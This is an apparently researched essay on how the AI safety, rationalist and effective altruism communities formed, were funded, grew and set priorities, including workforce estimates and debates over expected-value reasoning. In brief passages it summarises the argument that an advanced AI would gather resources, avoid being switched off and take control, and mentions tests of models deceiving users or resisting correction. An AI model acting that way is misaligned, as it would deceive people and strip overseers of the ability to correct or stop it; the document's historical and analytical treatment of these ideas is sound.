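# The Sociology of AI Safety Communities: How They Formed, How They Recruit and How They Set Priorities

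## How the communities formed and grew

AI safety is the research, policy work and advocacy meant to reduce the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or another catastrophe on that scale. That possibility is called AI risk, and "AI safety" can also refer to the people who work to reduce it. In its early years the field drew heavily on two movements that shared many members. The rationalist community grew around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong and aims to help people reason better. Effective altruism (EA) uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways to do the most good. Its followers compare problem areas, which they call causes, by how much an extra dollar or an extra career would achieve in each. Global health, animal welfare and AI risk are all causes, and they compete for the same money and people.

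In 2000, only a few people worried about AI risk, and they argued about it on internet mailing lists. It is now a leading concern of both movements and has its own workforce. Participants and scholars disagree about why it rose. Some think that arguments, and later evidence, persuaded people. Others point to recruiting, money and shared methods of reasoning. On a more suspicious account, effective altruism's insiders prioritized AI risk while presenting poverty relief to newcomers. Knowing who worried about AI, when, and who was paying them constrains these explanations but cannot decide between them.

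### The Singularity Institute and the rationalist blogs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, when he was twenty, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute was meant to hasten the singularity, a hypothetical point at which machines begin to improve themselves faster than people can follow. Within a few years, Yudkowsky had come to fear that a superintelligence, a machine far better than people at practically every kind of thinking, might pursue goals that left no room for people. By 2005, when the institute began operating in Silicon Valley, it had turned to identifying and managing such dangers, which AI scientists of the time largely ignored. It still aimed to design "friendly AI", a system whose goals would stay compatible with human ones however far it developed.

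In 2006 the institute began running a conference called the Singularity Summit, at first with Stanford University and with funding from the technology investor Peter Thiel. Much of the early interest came from transhumanists, who believe people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson had argued about machine intelligence on a transhumanist mailing list in the 1990s. The Summit also brought together people who feared advanced AI and people who wanted to build it. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met Thiel through the 2010 event. He became an early investor in DeepMind, the AI company they founded that year with Mustafa Suleyman.

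The institute still had modest means, and in 2011 its offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley. In December 2012 it sold its name, its web domain and the Summit, and in January 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Its influence came mostly through writing. Hanson started Overcoming Bias in 2006, sponsored by an Oxford research institute that Bostrom directed, and for long stretches Yudkowsky posted there almost daily. His posts up to 2009, known as the Sequences, cover probability, cognitive biases (systematic errors in human judgement) and habits that help people notice when they are wrong. They often return to machine intelligence, which they treat as the subject where bad reasoning would do the most harm. In 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new site, LessWrong, where readers could publish their own posts and vote on one another's.

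For its first weeks, the site asked contributors not to discuss AI or the singularity, so that the topic would not dominate the new community. A sympathetic reading is that Yudkowsky wanted people to learn to reason first and then reach their own conclusions about AI. A sceptic could answer that he was building an audience for a conclusion he already held. The request is consistent with either motive, and he may have had both.

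Between 2010 and 2015 Yudkowsky serialised *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction in which the young wizard applies the scientific method to magic. In a 2013 survey, a quarter of LessWrong's users said they had found the site through it. Slate Star Codex, a blog started by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander in 2013, became the community's other main gathering place. The readers tended to have a background in science or engineering, to be interested in self-improvement and to distrust the academic humanities.

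In 2012, Anna Salamon, Julia Galef and others founded the Center for Applied Rationality in Berkeley to teach the rationalist community's techniques in workshops. The center came out of the Singularity Institute's circle, and at the end of 2016 its leaders announced that they would concentrate on helping people think about AI risk. By then the community had much of what a movement needs: a body of texts, meeting places, a training center and a research institute. A single founder was behind most of it, and he had been worried about AI since before the first blog post. The rise of AI risk among the rationalists is easy to explain because the concern was there from the beginning, although many readers who came for the essays on reasoning did not share it at first.

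Bostrom brought the same concern into a university in 2005, when he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Its researchers studied existential risks, meaning dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, including advanced AI, engineered diseases and nuclear war. The institute stayed small until Oxford closed it in 2024, but it mattered because the philosophers who were about to start effective altruism worked in the same city and, in one case, in the same office.

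### Effective altruism

Effective altruism began with efforts to relieve poverty. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld worked at an American hedge fund, wanted to give to charity and could not find out what charities achieved with the money. In 2007 they left to found GiveWell, which investigates this question and has mostly recommended health programmes in poor countries, such as distributing mosquito nets. In 2009 the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in Oxford, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. The pledge covered only poverty relief until 2014, when Giving What We Can opened it to every cause.

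Both groups owed something to the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that a well-off person who lets distant strangers die of want does wrong, much like someone who walks past a drowning child. The groups added measurement to this argument, because if a stranger's life counts as much as a neighbour's, it matters a great deal which of two charities saves more lives for the same sum.

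In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good and is named after roughly the number of hours in a working life. The focus had moved from where to give to what work to do. This arguably suited AI risk better than poverty relief, because AI risk was a small cause that needed researchers as much as donations. In the same year, the Oxford organisations formed an umbrella body and voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism, which gave the movement its name.

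Some of the founders already had ties to the other community. Ord was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, which later shared its offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. A philosophical argument connected the two kinds of work. If humanity survives, people in the distant future may vastly outnumber those alive today. If they count as much as people alive today, even a small reduction in the chance of extinction could do more good than a large and certain benefit to the living. The conclusion depends on whether anyone can change that chance, which many who accept the moral premise doubt. MacAskill and Ord later named this position longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration, or among the most important, in deciding what to do.

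Around 2011, effective altruists focused on poverty in most of their public statements and donations, while a few of the movement's most influential people took extinction seriously as philosophers. The movement's defenders and critics agree on this, but they disagree about whether the founders concealed their interest in extinction or had not yet decided how much weight to give it.

### Where the two movements met

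The movements shared readers before they shared institutions. In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long case against donating to the Singularity Institute on LessWrong. He doubted both its arguments about AI and its competence as an organisation. The site's users, many of whom supported the institute, made the essay one of the most upvoted ever posted there. GiveWell and the Singularity Institute disagreed about almost everything that mattered to a donor, but they wrote for the same audience and accepted the same rules of argument.

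The communities soon became close geographically as well. GiveWell moved from New York to San Francisco in 2013, which put it a short train ride from MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality. The Bay Area rationalist community was also close-knit offline, and many members lived in shared houses. A person who arrived through an interest in malaria nets could meet many people socially who worked on AI.

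Conferences made the contact regular. Leverage Research, a Bay Area organisation that studied psychology and social change, hosted the first Effective Altruism Summit in 2013, where people from the charity side spent several days with people from MIRI and its circle. By 2015 the summit had grown into EA Global, the movement's largest gathering, with events in Oxford, Melbourne and on Google's campus in Mountain View. Elon Musk, Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and MIRI's director, Nate Soares, sat on a main-stage panel about AI risk at the Google event, eight years after GiveWell was founded.

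The rationalist and effective altruist communities overlap, but some members of each do not identify with the other. Others share most of the beliefs and most of the friends but call themselves "rationalist-adjacent" or "EA-adjacent". This makes membership hard to measure. A survey of people who identify with effective altruism misses those who avoid the label, and nobody knows how many of them work in AI safety.

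### A book and the first large grants

AI risk became a respectable subject outside these circles with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press published in 2014. The book's core argument has four steps. Machines could come to far exceed human intelligence. A system's intelligence does not determine its goals, so a more intelligent system would not necessarily have kinder ones. Almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both help it achieve that goal. A system far enough ahead, with goals slightly wrong, might therefore take control and keep it. Yudkowsky and others had made most of these points online, but a book from an Oxford professor reached people who did not read their blogs. Musk and Bill Gates recommended it.

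In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn helped start in 2014, brought academic AI researchers and writers on AI risk together in Puerto Rico. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million, and by the summer it had divided about $7 million among 37 research projects. Many of the recipients were university scientists with no link to rationalism or effective altruism, so the field included outsiders from its first serious round of funding.

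A steadier source of money came from within the communities. GiveWell's partnership with Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, grew into Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Karnofsky led and that has since been renamed Coefficient Giving. In 2016 it funded a new Center for Human-Compatible AI under Russell at Berkeley, and in 2017 it granted $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. It also granted MIRI about $2.1 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, each over two years, although Karnofsky had earlier told LessWrong's readers not to fund the organization, then called the Singularity Institute.

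The movement's careers advice shifted towards AI at about the same time. In *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, 80,000 Hours says it has ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. Deep learning, the technique behind today's systems, was advancing quickly then, but nobody had yet seen a chatbot deceive a user or a model resist correction in a test. Experimental evidence of the kind 80,000 Hours now cites arrived years later, so it cannot have caused the original decision. Those who moved AI to the top of the list were persuaded by arguments, by trust in the people who made them, or by the views of their social circle.

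### The fall of FTX and the year of public attention

For a short time, it looked as if money would no longer be a constraint. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was an effective altruist. MacAskill had met him when Bankman-Fried was a student and encouraged him to earn a lot so that he could give it away. In February 2022, Bankman-Fried and his colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund, which hoped to spend between $100 million and $1 billion that year on the long-term future, with AI as a high priority. On 11 November 2022, FTX filed for bankruptcy, unable to return its customers' deposits. The fund's staff had resigned the day before and warned grantees that many promised grants would probably go unpaid. Some organisations that had already received money later had to negotiate with the bankruptcy estate to return it. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud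 a year after the collapse.

When FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, effective altruism lost a major donor and a good part of its reputation. AI safety became more dependent on Open Philanthropy, and people in the field had a new reason to distance themselves from the movement's name. Nineteen days after the filing, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Any comparison of opinions, recruits or grants between 2022 and 2023 therefore reflects both events, and it is rarely possible to tell how much of a change each one caused.

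In 2023 AI risk reached the general public. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. 80,000 Hours notes that hundreds of prominent AI scientists and other public figures signed it. In November the British government held an international summit at Bletchley Park and created an AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, to test advanced models. The United States announced a similar body. Also in November, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. Two of the directors who had voted against him had ties to effective altruism, and many newspaper readers first heard of the movement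 through this story.

MIRI, which Yudkowsky had founded to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI, drew the most drastic conclusion from these developments. Its leaders came to believe that further AI development would, by default, cause human extinction. During 2023 the institute shifted its priorities from technical research towards policy and public communication, a change it announced in January 2024. Its leaders called for an international agreement to halt progress towards machines smarter than people until scientists understood such systems far better and could secure them against misuse. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to a general audience in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

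### How many people work in AI safety

All the published numbers are estimates, and the early ones are not independent. 80,000 Hours used to give a figure of about 300 people for 2022. A commenter on Stephen McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) pointed out that this figure and the similar one in the standard introduction to effective altruism both drew on the same online database, AI Watch. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence for either figure. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* (Hilton, 2023) raised the figure to about 400, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of the 400 did technical research, and the rest worked on strategy, governance or advocacy. Hilton guessed that another 800 or so people held complementary roles, but was highly uncertain of that number.

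The most detailed count comes from McAleese (2025), *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*. He listed every organisation he could find that worked on AI safety and checked its staff page, LinkedIn and its publications. He then made what he called an intuitive guess at its full-time equivalents, the number of full-time posts its AI safety work would fill. The corrected version lists 67 active technical organisations and 49 non-technical ones. The results imply the following growth rates since his 2022 count.

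| Kind of work | Full-time equivalents, 2022 | Full-time equivalents, 2025 | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | about 300 | about 600 | 26% |
| Policy, governance, advocacy and other non-technical work | about 100 | about 500 | 71% |
| Total | about 400 | about 1,100 | 40% |

The 40% figure is the annual growth rate that takes 400 to 1,100 in three years, and it is probably too high. McAleese included organisations in 2025 that he had not listed in 2022, so part of the increase comes from a more complete count. This affects the non-technical figures most. In the first version of the 2025 list, organisations that existed before 2023 account for nearly 300 of the 489 non-technical posts, but the earlier count found only 100 non-technical posts in total. Either those organisations tripled in size in three years or the 2022 count missed many of them. The second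 explanation seems more likely for at least part of the gap, since the list includes established university centres and think tanks.

McAleese also fitted curves to the years from 2010 to 2025 and found slower growth, about 21% a year for technical positions and roughly 30% for non-technical ones. These estimates err in the opposite direction, understating growth, because he gave every organisation its present size for each year since its founding, which inflated the early totals. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, when it had only just been founded. A reader who had been around the field in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people then did research on extinction risk from AI, compared with about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that his number was too high.

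The two estimates of annual growth in technical research are close, although they cover different periods. One is 21% and biased downwards, and the other is 26% and biased upwards, so a reasonable estimate is about a quarter a year. Estimates for policy and advocacy range from 30% to 71%, which suggests that this side grew faster, but nobody has measured by how much.

A larger problem is that McAleese's total covers essentially only organisations with AI safety as a declared purpose. It leaves out a university scientist who works full-time on AI safety in an ordinary computer science department, and an engineer at an AI company who divides his week between safety and product work. McAleese estimated the size of company teams from their research agendas and publications, and he acknowledged that his estimates might be too low. One reader thought DeepMind's team had more than 40 people. McAleese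 counted 10 posts at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there put the technical staff at 18. The count included few Chinese groups. McAleese also overcounted in places. He listed 25 posts at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a member of its staff thought that perhaps a quarter of them concerned advanced AI.

On balance, the total of about 1,100 is too low. One of McAleese's readers noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and calculated that if the pattern held, the true number would be 50 to 100% higher. That would mean roughly 1,700 to 2,200 people in 2025. 80,000 Hours also says 1,100 may be an undercount, and estimates that "a few thousand" people work on major AI risks of all kinds, not only the risk that AI systems seize power. Todd told a reader of his newsletter he was confident that thousands of people, not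 tens of thousands, worked on misalignment, the problem of AI systems having goals their makers did not intend. He added that 80,000 Hours had commissioned further estimates, which remained unpublished. No reliable count for 2026 had appeared by that spring.

Whichever figure is right, the field is small. For comparison, 80,000 Hours notes that The Nature Conservancy, an American environmental charity, has between 3,000 and 4,000 employees. The imbalance is starker inside the AI companies. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) suggested that the people there whose job is to make the technology safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred, though this is only a columnist's rough estimate. Another of McAleese's readers compared his 21% with the AI industry, where OpenAI alone had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and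 estimated that work on making AI more capable was expanding by 30 to 40% a year. If so, organisations dedicated to safety have been growing more slowly than the industry they study.

### Who belongs today

Research on AI safety has spread through machine learning far faster than the dedicated organisations have hired. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences, accepted 9 papers on the subject in 2019, 48 in 2022 and 744 in 2025. In 2026, ICLR and ICML accepted 999 before NeurIPS had met. Safety's share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. These numbers come from a language model that sorted nearly 56,000 papers by title and abstract, using a broad definition of safety. The definition includes work on how users trick chatbots into breaking their rules, whether or not the researchers were concerned about extinction. The gap between research and hiring remains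 large even after a generous discount for such papers.

Most of the growth has come from outside the old networks. Of the nine safety papers in 2019, five had a traceable link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026, the same check found such a link in 150 of 954 papers, or 16%. It missed perhaps a tenth of the affiliations, too few to change this pattern. The dedicated organisations publish more every year but account for a falling share of the work.

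The organisations have also changed. About two in five of the jobs in the first version of McAleese's 2025 list were at organisations founded in 2023 or later. Independent nonprofits are still the most common kind, ranging from METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous abilities, to policy groups with two or three staff. Technical teams at four AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta) had about 90 jobs, almost certainly an undercount, and university research groups had about 130. Activists are a smaller and more recent group. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems, had about 20 full-time equivalent staff, and ControlAI, which lobbies for strict limits, had about 10.

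Within two years of the Bletchley summit, governments had become large employers in the field. The British institute had about 75 technical and non-technical posts, the European Union's AI Office had 50, and the American counterpart had 10. Officials who apply European AI law in Brussels may have come from competition policy or consumer protection, and may never have read LessWrong or heard of Giving What We Can.

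The list also includes some organisations whose staff might not expect to be counted as part of AI safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute in London and the AI Now Institute in New York each appear with 15 posts. Both are best known for AI ethics, the research and advocacy concerned mainly with harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of labour. Many people in AI ethics regard the preoccupation with extinction as a distraction from those harms, so counting these organisations as AI safety makes the field larger but also includes its critics.

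New people continue to join, mainly through research fellowships, which are expected to produce between 2,000 and 2,500 graduates in 2026, more than the entire workforce McAleese counted. Some will not find jobs in the field, and others will have joined with no interest in effective altruism. Yet much of what is known about attitudes in these communities comes from surveys of effective altruists. Effective altruists wrote the early arguments and supplied much of the early money, but their current share of the people doing the work is unknown and probably declining.

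## The view that arguments and evidence persuaded members

Members say they wanted to do as much good as possible, had no prior commitment to any cause, and chose AI risk after comparing several causes and finding that work on it promised the most good. Effective altruists call this openness cause neutrality. In 2015 the Vox journalist Dylan Matthews complained that a movement against global poverty was turning into one that funds computer science. Several effective altruists replied in *Effective altruism is a big tent* that the movement had always been about challenging received wisdom and using evidence.

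This explanation is more plausible because the same people had already accepted other unfashionable conclusions on the basis of arithmetic. *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), Scott Alexander's reply to Matthews on Slate Star Codex, lists some of them. A would-be doctor may cure more disease by working at a hedge fund and donating the salary, and someone who wants to reduce suffering should perhaps think mostly about chickens. Concern for chickens is hard to explain as self-flattery, a charge critics can make about AI risk because it makes programmers' own skills the ones that save the world.

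### How the comparison works

Effective altruists usually compare causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Neglectedness is how little money and work the problem already receives, which matters because the first people to work on something tend to find the easiest gains. Tractability is how much of the problem extra effort would solve. In the stricter version of the method, these are factors to multiply:

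good done per extra dollar = (good done by solving 1% of the problem) × (percentage of the problem solved by 1% more resources) × (percentage by which a dollar increases resources)

The intermediate units cancel, so the formula is only a way of breaking one hard guess into three easier ones.

Around 2015, AI risk was unusually neglected. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each and found little other funding apart from Elon Musk's $10 million gift. Another million dollars would have raised the two organizations' combined budget by half, but would have increased global spending on malaria by well under 0.1%. Neglect alone is a weak reason to fund a problem, however, because donors also neglect problems that nobody can solve. AI safety had no record of success by which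 to judge how tractable it was.

An example shows how much depends on the inputs. Suppose a donor has $10 million. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites GiveWell's estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life, so the donor could save 2,000 people from malaria. The numbers for AI are invented. Suppose a $1 billion research programme would remove a hundredth of the risk that AI causes human extinction this century, and $10 million buys a hundredth of that effect. The gift then removes one ten-thousandth of the risk. If the risk is 10%, the gift lowers it by one in 100,000. The gift would almost certainly save nobody, but a one in 100,000 chance of saving all 8 billion people alive is worth 80,000 lives in expectation, meaning on average over many such gambles.

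The right-hand column below also includes 10¹⁶ future lives, Nick Bostrom's figure for a population of a billion living on Earth for another billion years.

| Assumed chance that AI causes extinction this century | Expected lives saved, counting people alive now | Expected lives saved, counting future people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80,000 | 100 billion |
| 1% | 8,000 | 10 billion |
| 0.1% | 800 | 1 billion |
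| One in a million | 0.8 | 1 million |

A donor who counts only the living should prefer AI safety if the risk is above 0.25% and bed nets if it is below, while one who also counts future people should prefer AI safety in every row. The guess about the research programme's effect matters as much as the guess about the risk. If the programme would remove a ten-thousandth of the risk instead of a hundredth, the 80,000 lives in the top row become 800, and bed nets would save more.

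### Future generations and people alive now

People often confuse two arguments for putting AI risk first. The older, longtermist argument rests on the number of possible future people and does not require a high probability of catastrophe. Holden Karnofsky, the GiveWell co-founder, recalled that the people who introduced him to it pointed him to an essay of about five pages by Bostrom, which concludes that anyone who wants to maximise expected good should simply minimise existential risk.

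The near-term argument is that AI could kill everyone now alive, within decades, so even someone who cares only about family and neighbours has reason to worry. The argument depends on the probability being substantial and the danger fairly close. *Simplify EA pitches to holy shit x risk*, a post on the movement's discussion site, recommended leading with this argument and treated longtermism as an unnecessary distraction for newcomers. The post also conceded that someone could accept the case and still reasonably think global poverty or factory farming a bigger problem. A commenter objected that this concession reversed the post's conclusion. The objection is sound because showing that AI risk is serious does not show that it should take priority over distributing bed nets. That further conclusion requires either giving weight to future generations or accepting probabilities like those in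 the upper rows of the table.

A jump in what AI systems can do should matter a great deal to someone who relies on the near-term argument. It should matter less to a longtermist who would have prioritized preventing extinction even if the risk were one in a million, though it might shift his focus from engineered pandemics to AI.

### Tiny chances and vast stakes

*My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021) reprints extracts from the article Matthews wrote after the 2015 EA Global conference at Google. He says people there commonly told him that even a minuscule chance of reducing AI risk outweighed global poverty, because 10⁵² future lives were at stake. He objected that nobody can estimate such chances. A $1,000 donation to MIRI might cut the risk by 10⁻¹⁷, which would make it a brilliant gift, or by about 10⁻⁶⁶, which would make it worthless. Philosophers call reasoning from tiny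 chances of huge payoffs Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger talks someone out of his wallet by promising an unimaginably large reward.

Alexander answered that 10⁻⁶⁶ is far from a modest guess. He imagined a researcher who wins the lottery twice and then, when about to switch on a dangerous AI, is carried off by a tornado, hit by a meteorite and blown up by terrorists. He also included a tied presidential election. The combined odds came to about 10⁻⁶⁵, still higher than Matthews's figure. This refutes the figure but leaves much of Matthews's worry unanswered. If 10⁵² lives are at stake, practically any sensible probability leads to the same conclusion, so evidence about AI hardly matters.

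The better reply is that the leading advocates did not argue this way. MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015) assigned a high probability to AI safety becoming a critically important area of computer science. Karnofsky found that key staff at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute generally claimed probabilities of at least 1% or 10% for the scenarios that mattered. But he also recalled that most of the MIRI supporters he met in earlier years had relied on an infinitesimal chance of success. His account and what Matthews heard at Google suggest that the leaders rejected an argument that many of their supporters found persuasive.

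Thorstad disputes the size of the stakes rather than the small probabilities. The right-hand column of the table assumes that if humanity survives AI this century, it will survive for a billion years. *High risk, low reward* (2023) uses a simple model in which each century has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. The future is worth four centuries if the risk is 20% per century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%. Removing this century's risk entirely gains at most the value of one more century, because the survivors face the same risk in the next. Cutting the risk by a given number of percentage points is therefore less valuable when the risk is high, although most people who warn of extinction assume the opposite.

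Thorstad's other paper applies the point to published calculations. Bostrom estimated that lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. Thorstad replies that for humanity to have even a millionth of a percent chance of lasting a billion years, the risk of extinction in every century would have to fall to about two in a million. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20%. He also reworked an estimate of what $250 billion spent on preventing biological catastrophes could achieve. On the estimate's most favourable assumptions, an extra year of life cost between 13 cents and $5. With a total extinction risk of 20% per century, it cost $50 to $200, compared with about $100 for the best global health work. A third complaint is that such calculations leave out the possibility that the world's population will shrink.

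Under Thorstad's model, if total risk is 20% per century and the population stays at 8 billion, the gift in the top row of the invented example is worth 400,000 lives instead of 100 billion. That is still 200 times better than bed nets. In the bottom row, the gift is worth 4 lives, and bed nets are far better. Without the astronomical numbers, longtermists can no longer ignore how probable the catastrophe is.

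Longtermists can escape this result if the danger is temporary. If risk is high now but will fall to a very low level once humanity learns to manage new technologies, surviving this century secures an enormous future. Some expect AI to lower the risk, since a superintelligent system with the right goals could help prevent later disasters. Thorstad finds this hypothesis poorly supported, but the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) rejects his conclusion in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. A longtermist might also say that the hypothesis need not be likely, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of the billion-year future would still make the gift in the top row worth 100 million lives. But this argument multiplies a small probability by a vast stake, which is what Matthews complained about.

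### How Holden Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky's conversion is unusually well documented because he published his doubts years before he gave them up. In a GiveWell blog post (GiveWell, 2010), he accepted that AI carried enormous risks and potential benefits but did not think the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, was a strong opportunity for donors. He explained why in a long criticism of the institute, *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012).

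Karnofsky thought that switching on the "friendly AI" the institute hoped to design had a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster, however carefully its makers had checked their proofs that it was safe, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a tool. A tool such as Google Maps finds the best route and displays it, and the driver decides what to do, whereas an agent carries out the best action it finds. Nearly all existing software worked as a tool, so he expected advanced AI to do so too. His complaints about the organisation included a theft in 2009 of almost $119,000 from a budget of $541,000, and he gave a lot of weight to its lack of impressive endorsements. The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, conceded that the complaints were either correct or not yet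 answered in clear writing.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, described himself as an advocate of the work he had once doubted. The fuller version, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, explains how his view changed. He had assumed that AI experts had strong reasons to dismiss the risk but did not bother to state them. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he got to know people in machine learning, who gave him the impression that their colleagues were uninterested in the subject but had no concrete arguments against it. He had also skimmed *Superintelligence* before publication, found its message very similar to MIRI's, and expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it. Instead, Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem, the published criticisms seemed weak, and no AI researcher Karnofsky came across argued that advanced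 AI would be a tool. Reports from the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

Progress in AI also influenced him. Deep learning and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, made it seem that agents would be easier to build than tools and that it would be very hard to see how a system reached its decisions. During 2015 he also changed his mind about how soon AI might transform the world. He still hesitated because Musk's money might have meant that the cause was no longer neglected, and he recommended the cause only after his foundation had surveyed the field.

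This broadly fits the members' explanation, but Karnofsky had known the central argument since 2007, and he was moved most by how experts responded to it, or failed to. That is a respectable reason to change one's mind, and his 2012 criticism had already said that better endorsements would affect his view. A sceptic could answer that the responses of researchers who had barely considered the question were weak evidence in either direction. Karnofsky also wrote his account when his foundation was starting to spend heavily on AI risk, which gave him a reason to present the change as well considered. His earlier posts confirm what he believed and when, but they cannot confirm why he changed his mind.

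### Arguments and trusted friends

Matthews suspected a different kind of persuasion, writing that the computer science majors "have convinced each other" (quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?*, 2015). Karnofsky raised the possibility that his changing social circle had influenced him, but called it a relatively minor factor. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute before joining Open Philanthropy and knew the community much better than Karnofsky did.

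Karnofsky's account contains stronger evidence of social influence than the detail about the housemate. As his opinion of effective altruists improved, he became more willing to believe that they had reasoned carefully about AI, and coming to believe them about AI improved his opinion of them further. He also resolved to give more weight in future to arguments that the relevant people in the community took seriously. Open Philanthropy openly says that these changes drove one another, and nobody, including Karnofsky, can say how far each would have gone alone.

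Trusting a friend who has studied a question is often sensible, because no one can check everything. But when many people trust the same few friends, a hundred converts may represent only a handful of independent judgements, and their agreement looks like much better evidence than it is. Friends also decide which arguments a person hears and how long he keeps listening. Asking members why they changed their minds does not show whether the arguments or the friendships persuaded them, because someone persuaded by his friends will sincerely cite the arguments they gave him.

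Patterns across many people are more informative. If the members' explanation is right, individuals who once ranked AI risk low should later rank it high. A rising average in surveys of effective altruists is not enough to show this, because the average can also rise if newcomers arrive already worried and sceptics leave. These changes of mind should follow a book, a course or a visible advance in AI more often than a new job or a grant. Informed outsiders with no friends in the movement and no money at stake should also become more worried about catastrophe once they have considered the arguments. Many may still prefer to fund malaria bed nets, because arguments about AI cannot settle how much the interests of future people matter.

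## The view that recruiting, money and shared methods produced the consensus

A second explanation of the rise of concern about AI risk holds that a well-funded network recruited people, taught them its methods and gave them work that produced further reasons for concern, and that agreement about AI risk grew out of this cycle. People can find an argument convincing and still have encountered it only because of a student club, a fellowship or a job advertisement. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* offers the fullest version of this explanation. Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, who met at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, published it in 2024 in *First Monday*, an online journal about the internet. It examines how the AI safety community develops and maintains itself through its social, intellectual and organisational practices.

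The lead author, Shazeda Ahmed, said on the philosophy podcast Overthink, in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that the group began in 2022 by looking at the FTX Future Fund to see who did AI safety work, and turned early on to the careers site 80,000 Hours. The paper covers four "sites" where the community produces and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. It is an initial overview of one community and mostly leaves out parallel groups, such as AI ethics. Ahmed's interviews with people who work on aligning AI with human values belong to a separate study, and she was still presenting preliminary findings from it in May 2025, according to the Science & Justice Research Center (2025) in Santa Cruz.

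### Epistemic communities and epistemic cultures

The political scientist Peter Haas made "epistemic community" ("epistemic" means concerned with knowledge) a standard term in 1992, to explain why governments often follow a network of experts when they face an unfamiliar technical problem. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) quotes his definition, in which members have "recognised expertise and competence" in a subject and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. They also share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging whether a claim is valid, and a policy project. Examples include climate scientists and the network of nuclear scientists and strategists behind the 1972 treaty that limited defences against ballistic missiles.

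Ahmed and colleagues use a looser definition, a community with clear shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. It doesn't require recognised expertise, and nearly every research field would meet it. By Haas's definition, the people who worried about AI in 2005 hardly qualified, since most AI scientists ignored them. They came much closer in 2023, when governments began asking them for advice, but even then it was unclear how much influence the advice had. Frazier (2024) wrote *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* just after American senators had published a roadmap for AI policy, which included a section on risks but made headlines for promoting innovation.

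Writers also define the community's boundary differently. Belfield, who worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, applied the same concept to a much wider "AI community" that included campaigners against autonomous weapons, fairness researchers, and Google employees who protested against a military contract.

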